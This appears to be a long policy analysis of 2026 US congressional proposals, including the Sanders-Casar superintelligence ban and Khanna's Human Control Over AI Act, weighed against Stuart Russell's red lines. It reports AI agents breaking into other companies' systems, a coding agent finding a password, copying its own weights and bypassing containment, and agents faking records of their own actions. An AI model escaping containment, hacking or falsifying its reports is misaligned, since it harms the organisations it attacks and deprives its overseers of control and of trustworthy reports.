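The bill also covers less capable systems that have certain dangerous abilities, but its sponsors have described this part differently at different times. On September 3, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office listed systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" among those the bill would ban. In their one-page summary, Sanders and Casar instead wrote that a new agency would supervise the removal of capabilities for subverting shutdown commands and "conducting unauthorized cyberattacks." They kept that version in their September 23 release.

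Casar also told reporters about a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call reported that these include the capacity to deceive humans, modify the system's own functions, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. But Stan, citing the sponsors' section-by-section summary, describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for.

A developer can be prosecuted from the day it builds the model if having the ability is illegal, but it can fix the model and keep it if the agency supervises the ability's removal.

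A ban on the capacity to deceive would be far too broad if a court read it literally. Nearly any chatbot can write a convincing lie on request, and a model that couldn't would probably be bad at writing fiction. The sponsors presumably mean systems that deceive the people in charge of them, as in the Beijing statement of 2024, and the bill would work better if it were limited to those systems.

Removing the capacity for "unauthorized" cyberattacks raises a similar problem. Breaking into a computer takes the same skill whether or not its owner has agreed, so an engineer can't remove only the capacity for unauthorized attacks, and security companies pay for that skill. Training can make a model less likely to attack without permission, but that changes its behavior rather than its capabilities. Russell's approach seems better here because a rule against entering a computer without its owner's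 permission would let companies keep a useful skill while holding them responsible when a model misused it.

### The pause and the new department

According to Stan, the bill would immediately pause work on advanced AI, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in Romney's and Hawley's bills. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI and said he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

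The pause would end once a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Full staffing is an odd condition, because large government departments nearly always have vacancies. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and approving lenient rules.

After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public. Bengio requested nearly the same thing in December 2023. These rules would also fill a gap in the earlier Senate bills, whose strongest controls applied around the time of release. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, and under the Sanders-Casar bill its developer would have needed the department's permission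 to train it.

Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could also order existing systems that are potentially dangerous "disconnected from the internet, modified or rendered inoperative". Rendering a hosted model inoperative has the same effect as recalling it, and the milder options might let customers keep using a model that was safe without internet access. But the department would decide case by case, whereas Russell wanted the violation itself to trigger withdrawal.

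### Destroying a model and dissolving its developer

The sponsors want any superintelligence destroyed under supervision, which in practice would mean deleting the model's weights and every copy of them. An emergency order under the AI Kill Switch Act would instead require the company to preserve the weights. Destruction makes more sense for a system that Congress never wants anyone to run, and lawmakers would not have to write conditions for the model's return.

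Destroying a system would work only if officials found it early. A system that could disempower humanity might resist, and nobody could destroy all the copies of an open-weight model. Destruction therefore seems most useful for a model that a company has just trained and still keeps on its own machines.

The penalties are the heaviest of any AI bill discussed so far. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, twice the maximum in Romney's bill, and the sponsors compare this to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as legal action forcing a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. The government could also seize intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation. It would need to secure the model before dissolving the company, since the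 company's engineers would know best where its copies were.

According to Tom's Guide, the prison terms would apply to certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who violate the law recklessly. Recklessness generally means ignoring a known, serious risk. This standard would largely avoid the unfairness of jailing people for accidents they took reasonable care to prevent. Executives would have a good defense if their approved model turned out to be more capable than anyone expected, but little excuse for training a very large model during the pause.

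The ban also covers acquiring and distributing superintelligence. That could matter for open-weight models, because the ban would apply to a website that distributed a banned model as well as to the company that built it.

### Khanna's ban on models that change themselves

Khanna gave CNBC a summary of his Human Control Over AI Act, and CNBC reported on it on September 28. The next day, Stan (2026) wrote in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that Khanna still planned to introduce the bill and that her outlet had not seen it. It is unclear whether he has introduced it since, and no text appears to be public.

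The bill would ban models that recursively self-improve, meaning they build better versions of themselves, which then do the same. It would also ban models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity, so it would eventually become a licensing rule.

This comes closer to a behavioral red line than the superintelligence ban does, because changing a shutdown control is an act, and investigators could look for evidence of it in the developer's logs. But a ban on "models that" do something can cover either models that have done it or models that are able to. Khanna's television comments suggest that he is thinking of ability, at least for self-improvement. According to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*, he described "AI that can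 train itself" and said that companies do not have this technology yet and should not reach the point of using it.

Prohibiting a system based on what it is able to do is reasonable if the aim is to stop a technology before it exists. This works less well for shutdown controls, because an agent's ability to change a control depends largely on the permissions its operator has given it. The same model could therefore be legal at one company and illegal at another. A rule based on what the model has done would be clearer for these controls.

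The coding agent would probably not violate Khanna's ban. It found a password, copied its weights, and bypassed its containment, but it did not improve itself, change its objectives, or alter the containment. A developer could make the same argument about the Hugging Face breach. The final text could close this gap by also covering models that evade their controls.

#### How much human involvement would make self-improvement legal?

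Sanders and Casar also worry about AI self-improvement. In their September 23 release, Casar promised to halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", and he told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Khanna supports their bill.

The three lawmakers seem to disagree on whether self-improvement has already begun. Khanna thinks it is still beyond current technology. The Sanders-Casar release claims that AI models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both statements can be true if a ban applies only when no human is involved in the process. But a company could then comply by having one engineer approve each training run, even if the engineer understood little of what the AI had done. If partial automation counted, the ban might cover a lot of ordinary programming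 at AI companies. A workable law would need to specify which decisions a person must make and what they must understand first.

#### Licenses, auditors and criminal penalties

Most of Khanna's bill concerns companies rather than models. The new agency would license the training and deployment of models, and independent auditors would work inside every frontier lab and report to the agency. The agency would set standards for sandboxes, kill switches and air gaps, which physically separate a computer from outside networks, and add controls to stop models from escaping labs and moving around the internet. These controls are the closest the bill comes to Russell's concern about self-replication, but they would be duties to contain a model, and the reports do not mention a penalty if a model escapes despite them.

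Stan says the agency would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Meta's absence from the list is surprising, because Meta had also acknowledged that one of its models hacked another company. Perhaps the four are only examples, but if the bill names companies, Congress would have to amend the law whenever a new developer caught up with them.

Employees would face criminal penalties if they disabled safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, or if they knowingly deployed an unauthorized system. Because these offenses punish people for their own decisions, they would not apply if a model disabled its own kill switch without an employee's involvement. The ban on changing shutdown controls would cover that case, but it is unclear from the reported penalties what would happen to the developer.

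The bill would also make it a crime against humanity to deploy a model that destroys civilian populations, and require companies to carry extensive liability insurance before releasing models. The insurance requirement could do more to prevent accidents, because an insurer that expected to pay for break-ins would have a reason to insist on good containment. But insurers would have very little data for setting prices, and might refuse to cover the worst cases.

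### How do the two proposals compare with Russell's list?

| Russell's request | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Human Control Over AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Treat self-replication as a violation | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, but the agency would set controls against escape from labs |
| Treat break-ins as a violation | Lists unauthorized cyberattacks as a capability to remove under supervision | Not mentioned, apart from containment standards |
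| Require a kill switch, and require developers to use it | Department could order a system disconnected or disabled | Standards for kill switches, and a ban on models that change their own, but no reported duty to use one |
| Remove systems that break the rules from the market | Department could disable systems, and superintelligence must be destroyed | License needed for deployment, but no reported recall |
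| Withdraw systems that help build biological weapons | Would ban systems with this ability, by Casar's account | Not mentioned, apart from the crime of deploying a model that destroys civilian populations |
| Withdraw systems that defame people | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Require approval before release | Yes, and before development | Yes, and before training |

Both proposals cover licensing, which Russell endorsed but did not invent, more thoroughly than the specific behaviors he wanted penalized. The sponsors may have left out self-replication because they focused on self-improvement, and a model that makes an exact copy of itself is no more capable than before. But an exact copy on a stranger's server is still out of its developer's control. The Beijing statement put copying and improvement in the same red line, and these bills could easily do the same.

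The Sanders-Casar bill goes well beyond Russell on removal, because a developer could lose both its model and its company, but an official would have to decide this first. A developer whose model had copied itself would have no automatic duty to switch it off, so the speed of the response would depend on how quickly the developer told the department and the department acted.

### What did other sponsors choose?

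Most related bills from these months impose procedural requirements. The Stop Rogue AI Act uses standards, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) uses audits and disclosure, and the AI Incident Reporting Act requires reports.

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act addresses the same danger as Khanna's ban, but much more mildly. The bill, sponsored by George Whitesides (D-California) and Pat Harrigan (R-North Carolina), would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology track how far AI systems contribute to building new ones. In a release from Whitesides's office, Harrigan argued for understanding this trend "before the technology outruns our ability to measure it". The release presents the bill as a response to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing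 automated AI development.

Monitoring would not stop anyone from building a self-improving model. But Khanna's ban would be difficult to enforce without monitoring, because an agency can't tell when a company has exceeded a limit that nobody knows how to measure. The two bills would work well together, and the monitoring bill, which is milder, could pass first.

Two other 2026 texts address subjects close to Russell's. One is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a June amendment to a House bill proposed by Sherman, a California Democrat. It would extend a definition to AI that "may possess" the capability to cause "widespread loss of human oversight or control". The definition also covers signs of self-awareness, such as keeping an internal model of itself over time. It is another capability definition, and "may possess" makes it looser than most.

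The bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy to extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to "AI agent operators" is more promising as a rule on break-ins. It would change little for a case like OpenAI's if prosecutors still had to prove that a person meant the agent to enter someone else's computer. If it made operators responsible for break-ins they never requested, it would come closer to Russell's red line on hacking than either of the September bans.

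In September, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to fast-track pending AI oversight bills, citing agents that had escaped from controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

### Objections to the bans

Some people who share the sponsors' fears have reservations about how far the superintelligence bill would go. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who supports the AI Kill Switch Act, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Casar has addressed part of this concern by saying the bill would not pause all AI, but it is still unclear how a court would measure superintelligence or which existing models have the precursor abilities. A company would need to know both to tell whether its product was legal.

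The most common objection is that China would continue development while American companies stopped. President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". According to Global News, Sanders replied that avoiding the most dangerous AI would ultimately require the two countries to cooperate, just as nuclear arms control required cooperation during the Cold War. His bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements and would also use export controls to slow development abroad.

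The comparison with arms control is a better argument for a treaty than for an immediate American pause. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their arsenals through negotiation, and neither disarmed first in the hope that the other would follow. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people oppose a mandatory pause without an international agreement. He said that letting companies choose their own level of risk "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a good argument against voluntary commitments, but it doesn't address what China would do during the pause.

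Khanna argued that China "doesn't want to lose control over AI models either", and that its closed political system gives it even more to fear from self-improving AI. He wants a treaty with verification and some monitoring of frontier labs. If he is right about China's interests, a narrow ban on self-improvement should be easier to negotiate than a ban on superintelligence, because each country could give up a dangerous method while still competing to build better AI. His bill would bind American companies before any treaty existed, although it also asks the administration to seek enforceable agreements.

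Republican leaders object to any mandatory rules. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the people building the technology, and Trump said that companies would be "policing each other" because their own businesses were at stake, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. Johnson is right that most members of Congress know little about training AI models. Both proposals partly address this by leaving the technical rules to a specialist agency, and Sanders and Casar would add an advisory board of experts.

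Trump's argument looks weaker after the summer's breaches, which happened at companies that already had strong commercial reasons to avoid them. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office also noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each promised to stop or pause development if their technology outpaced their safeguards, and claimed that none had taken meaningful steps to back up that promise. That claim is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, which announced a two-week pause in some of its training in August. But a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, which is the sponsors' main point.

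Opponents have also called the sponsors alarmist. Sanders said he would rather be an alarmist than "a father or grandfather who is asleep at the wheel". The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that several AI company employees support his bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI safety researcher who said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Their support shows that informed people take the danger seriously, but it is weak evidence that this bill is the best way to reduce it.

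Sanders and Casar said their bill should be a top priority for Democrats if the party retook both chambers in the November midterms, according to Common Dreams. The bill was still in committee as of the most recent reports, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it in January. Trump would almost certainly veto it. He told the United Nations that his government would "encourage" superintelligence, and although he uses the word as a new name for AI in general, he clearly opposes slowing development. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes, so the sponsors would need many Republican votes.

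## Why did red lines appear so rarely in bills before mid-2026?

Russell asked the Senate in July 2023 to penalize AI systems that copy themselves or break into other computers. For the next three years, none of the main frontier AI bills in Congress contained a prohibition of that kind. Their sponsors said very little in public about the omission, so most of the evidence about their reasons is indirect.

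Lawmakers may not have taken the danger seriously until a public incident showed it was real. They may have lacked an accepted test of compliance, or an agency with authority over AI models. Companies may have opposed binding limits, and party leaders may have cared more about innovation and competition with China. Drafters may also have thought existing law already covered the problem.

### Did Congress need an incident?

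If lawmakers were waiting for an incident, we would expect prohibitions to appear soon after the first public breach and their sponsors to cite it. The dates of the prohibitions broadly fit this explanation.

| Date in 2026 | Incidents and company positions | Congress and the White House |
|---|---|---|
| June 4 | | Obernolte and Trahan release a draft of the Great American AI Act |
| July 11–13 | OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face | Lieu's draft AI Kill Switch Act carries a July 13 time stamp |
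| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role | |
| July 23 | | House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act |
| July 30 | Anthropic discloses break-ins at three organizations | |
| By August 6 | Meta discloses that a model hacked another company | |
| August 26 | METR and Redwood Research publish a review of the OpenAI breach | |
| September 3 | | Sanders and Casar announce their superintelligence ban; Gottheimer and Lawler introduce the Stop Rogue AI Act |
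| September 12 | Amodei calls for slower frontier development | |
| September 15 | | Ten House members ask leaders to speed up AI bills |
| September 23 | | Sanders and Casar introduce their ban |
| September 28 | | Khanna's planned ban becomes public |
| September 29 | Six companies sign the White House accord | Trump signs the accord |
| By mid-October | | Hawley and Murphy introduce a bill to extend the federal hacking law |
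| November 19 | | Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer outline the SAFE AI Act |

Break-ins by Anthropic's models dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), so AI systems were breaking into other organizations' computers about three months before the public knew. The table has no incident for Google because lawmakers and reporters who listed the summer's breaches named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

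Several sponsors linked their bills to the breaches. Lieu said that "unauthorized hacks of other companies" were a reason to pass his bill this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Casar called the OpenAI breach an "unprecedented moment in the history of technology" when he announced the superintelligence ban (Common Dreams). In November, Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

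But any of several other developments might have produced more bills without a breach. In May, researchers reported that several models could break into a vulnerable server and copy themselves there when asked. By early September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the idea of a government mechanism to slow the industry. An election was also approaching, and in one exit poll that Crowell & Moring cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

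Some of the bills were also less reactive than their dates suggest. Lieu's draft predates OpenAI's disclosure, and the FRONTIER Act came out of the June draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Hawley and Blumenthal included self-replication in a 2025 bill, when there had been no public breach, and Markey proposed his nuclear launch ban with no incident to prompt it.

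The breaches explain the urgency of the new bills better than they explain what the bills contain. Only the Sanders-Casar and Khanna proposals are outright bans, and neither one's published description mentions self-replication. The Hawley-Murphy bill might also amount to an outright ban.

### Tests, agencies and committees

Several drafters chose to gather evidence first or ask an agency to write the standards, as we would expect if the lack of an accepted test held them back. Thune's bill left testing standards to the Commerce Department. Hawley and Blumenthal stated in their bill that regulation should rest on "empirical testing", the closest any of these sponsors came to explaining publicly why they did not go further. Harrigan gave a similar reason for monitoring self-improving AI in 2026.

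The lack of a test is a good reason to be cautious about licenses, since a regulator needs some way to judge a model before its release, but it is a weaker reason to omit a red line, which a court can apply to what a model has already done. Legislators can also draft a bill before a test exists, as Romney and his cosponsors did when they gave a new office the power to veto a model's release based on an evaluation the office had yet to design.

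The lack of a federal agency with general authority over AI models explains even less about what the bills contain, because sponsors had no trouble choosing an agency. Romney chose Commerce, Hawley chose Energy, Lieu chose Homeland Security, and Sanders and Casar proposed a new department. A red line may not need a specialist agency anyway, since prosecutors and private plaintiffs can already enforce the federal hacking law in court without one.

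Divided authority matters more once a bill reaches Congress. The Great American AI Act was a 269-page draft that could have gone to as many as eight House committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), so Obernolte and Trahan split it into 11 bills. The House Science Committee approved the ones assigned to it in July, but by mid-September none had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act, which contains the safety rules, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and had not yet had a hearing.

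A single committee for AI might speed up AI bills, but Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. Disputes over jurisdiction slow every AI bill, whether or not it contains a prohibition.

### What would the companies accept?

If companies' opposition shaped the bills, the provisions that advance should be the ones companies can tolerate. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, described something similar. He told Saxena's outlet in September that disclosure, transparency and outside audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates, and that this part of the debate could move quickly.

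By early November, Anthropic had shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents. Registered outside evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent danger.

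The draft puts much tighter limits on Commerce's power to stop a model. Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and could ask only if there were a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Commerce presumably could no longer force a model offline with a letter, as Lutnick did in June. A model that copied itself to a stranger's server could stay on the market unless Commerce showed a risk on that scale.

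The draft shows what one company wanted in late 2026, but it is weak evidence about why earlier bills lacked red lines. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told senators in 2023 that he supported a required kill switch and some form of recall. It's unclear whether companies needed to lobby against red lines before July 2026, since hardly anyone in Congress was proposing them. Lobbying disclosures would not resolve this, because they list the bills and issues a company worked on but not what it asked for.

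The trade groups were warier than Anthropic. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, warned in March 2026 that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *'High IQ' Trump Says Nobody But He Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, a partisan commentary in the National Memo, claims that the industry spent millions through political action committees that oppose federal oversight, but gives no breakdown.

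The industry sometimes loses in Congress. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, a fight that Broadband Breakfast counts as a loss for tech companies. But that vote only preserved the states' power to regulate, and senators may find it easier to leave a decision to the states than to impose federal limits.

### Innovation, China and the president

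Even mild federal rules stalled, as one would expect if leaders' priorities were the obstacle. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in June Trump set up a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government before release.

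RedState's *Trump* (2026) reported that Trump responded to the calls for tougher rules on September 14 by writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and adding, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson had said the day before that any regulation had to be "a partnership with the industry itself".

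The events of September also help distinguish the leaders' opposition from the companies'. On September 12, Amodei called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported him. Trump did not change his position, and Vice President JD Vance said that AI companies asking for regulation seemed "like a bit of a Trojan Horse". Pressure from those three companies therefore can't be the main reason the White House rejected binding rules that month.

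Trump's opposition cannot explain why red lines were rare in the bills of 2023 and 2024, because Joe Biden was president and Democrats controlled the Senate. Members also don't need their leaders' permission to introduce a bill. But sponsors who hope to pass a bill have to anticipate objections, and this shows in their language. Romney called his bill the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, and Lieu said of his own bill, "We don't slow down how they build their models."

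Concern about innovation and China better explains why the bills failed than why they left out red lines. A sponsor who worried mainly about slowing innovation should have preferred a red line to a license, because a company under a red line can build and release what it likes until its system misbehaves, while a company that needs a license has to wait for approval. Yet Blumenthal and Hawley proposed licenses in 2023, and Romney proposed a veto over release.

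#### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The one-page text calls for four layers of oversight, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. A company would monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and assign oversight to an independent board committee.

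The accord comes surprisingly close to one of Russell's red lines. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that each company should prevent its models from hacking or entering technical systems they aren't meant to enter. Lieu's list of incidents that could justify a shutdown does not name break-ins. But the accord has no penalty for a company whose model breaks into another company, no common testing method, and no common auditor.

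Trump called the accord "morally binding". Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the signers only "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls. They use "will" only when promising to meet regularly and develop standards. The writer, who used to negotiate binding agreements for the federal committee that reviews foreign investments, says that any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from such a contract. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

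The accord allows that its measures could later become law. It also suggests that, by September 2026, neither the president nor the largest companies objected to describing AI break-ins as unacceptable. They disagreed with the sponsors of stricter bills mostly over enforcement.

### Was existing law enough?

Trump made this argument in his September 14 post: "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" RedState took him to mean that his administration had proved it with its earlier moves against Anthropic, including the June export controls. He was partly right about the government's power to take a model offline, but the hacking law probably doesn't cover a company whose agent unexpectedly breaks into a computer system.

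Trump's post is also evidence of what an opponent of new rules thought, not of what the people who drafted bills years earlier thought. If the drafters had considered existing law sufficient, they would probably have left out computer break-ins but addressed self-replication, which the hacking law does not make an offense. Their bills prohibited neither. Congressional staff in 2023 could easily have assumed that the hacking law would cover AI agents, because hacking was already a crime, but there is little sign that anyone relied on this. The Hawley-Murphy bill suggests that the gap became obvious only after the breach.

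### Why did the breaches produce so few bans?

Lawmakers could be alarmed by the breaches without asking for a prohibition, as the letter of September 15 shows. Seven Democrats and three Republicans, led by Beyer and Trahan and including Lieu, Obernolte and Jacobs, wrote to Johnson and to Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader. The signers called the breaches "warning shots" and asked for legislation to strengthen "AI oversight, security, and transparency", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026).

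The lawmakers cited serious evidence from a METR and Redwood review, which had found that OpenAI's agents sometimes faked records of their own actions. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* reported that about 7 percent of the transcripts examined contained a successful fake, although the reviewers described this as small-scale.

The bills the lawmakers wanted to advance were much less dramatic. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* lists the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, under which the Federal Trade Commission would set reporting standards on training data and algorithms, along with the CREATE AI Act and separate bills on AI risk management and AI's environmental impacts. None of these seems likely to make a break-in illegal, and the last has nothing to do with the breaches. The group wanted to act quickly,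 and the bills that could move fastest were ones that members had already written and negotiated, mostly to address other problems.

House leaders resisted calls to move faster on AI. Solender (2026) reported in *Scoop* on September 11 that a letter had urged Speaker Johnson to cancel the coming recess. House Democrats who wanted to delay the recess argued that "reasonable minds may disagree about precisely how Congress should regulate" AI but not about the need to act, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Johnson instead canceled a day of votes, and the recess before the midterms started a day early, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

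Lawmakers also had a sensible reason to start with monitoring, since a ban does little if nobody notices violations. OpenAI, for example, did not know for about a week that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The letter criticized reliance on companies' "self-selected public reporting" and called for independent oversight. But Congress could require reports and ban break-ins in the same bill, so the need for monitoring better explains why sponsors included reporting than why they left out a ban.

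The search for Republican support probably matters more. The AI Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act, the Stop Rogue AI Act, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act and the planned SAFE AI Act all have sponsors from both parties. They rely on reports, audits, standards, monitoring or emergency powers, and the standards in the Stop Rogue AI Act are voluntary. The broad bans came from Sanders, Casar and Khanna. Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, proposed on October 1 requiring every AI company to have a federal charter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Hawley and Murphy's bill is the main bipartisan exception, and it builds on an existing crime.

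Another possible cause of the pattern is that members who want a ban don't bother to look for a Republican partner. The next Congress will be a better test. If Republican votes were the main obstacle, Democrats are likely to propose more prohibitions once they control both chambers in January.

Early signs suggest that red lines will remain rare in new bills. Jacobs and her cosponsors announced the SAFE AI Act after the election, and their outline still combines safety frameworks and incident reports with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Broadband Breakfast quotes Lieu describing the bill he is drafting as "a strong AI testing, auditing and disclosure bill". Trahan may go ahead with a new version of the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, her Republican coauthor. If she does, according to Lau and colleagues' roundup, she would preserve stronger state laws, expand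 incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new ones. Khanna has proposed prohibiting self-improvement, but there is no report that Trahan plans to do the same.
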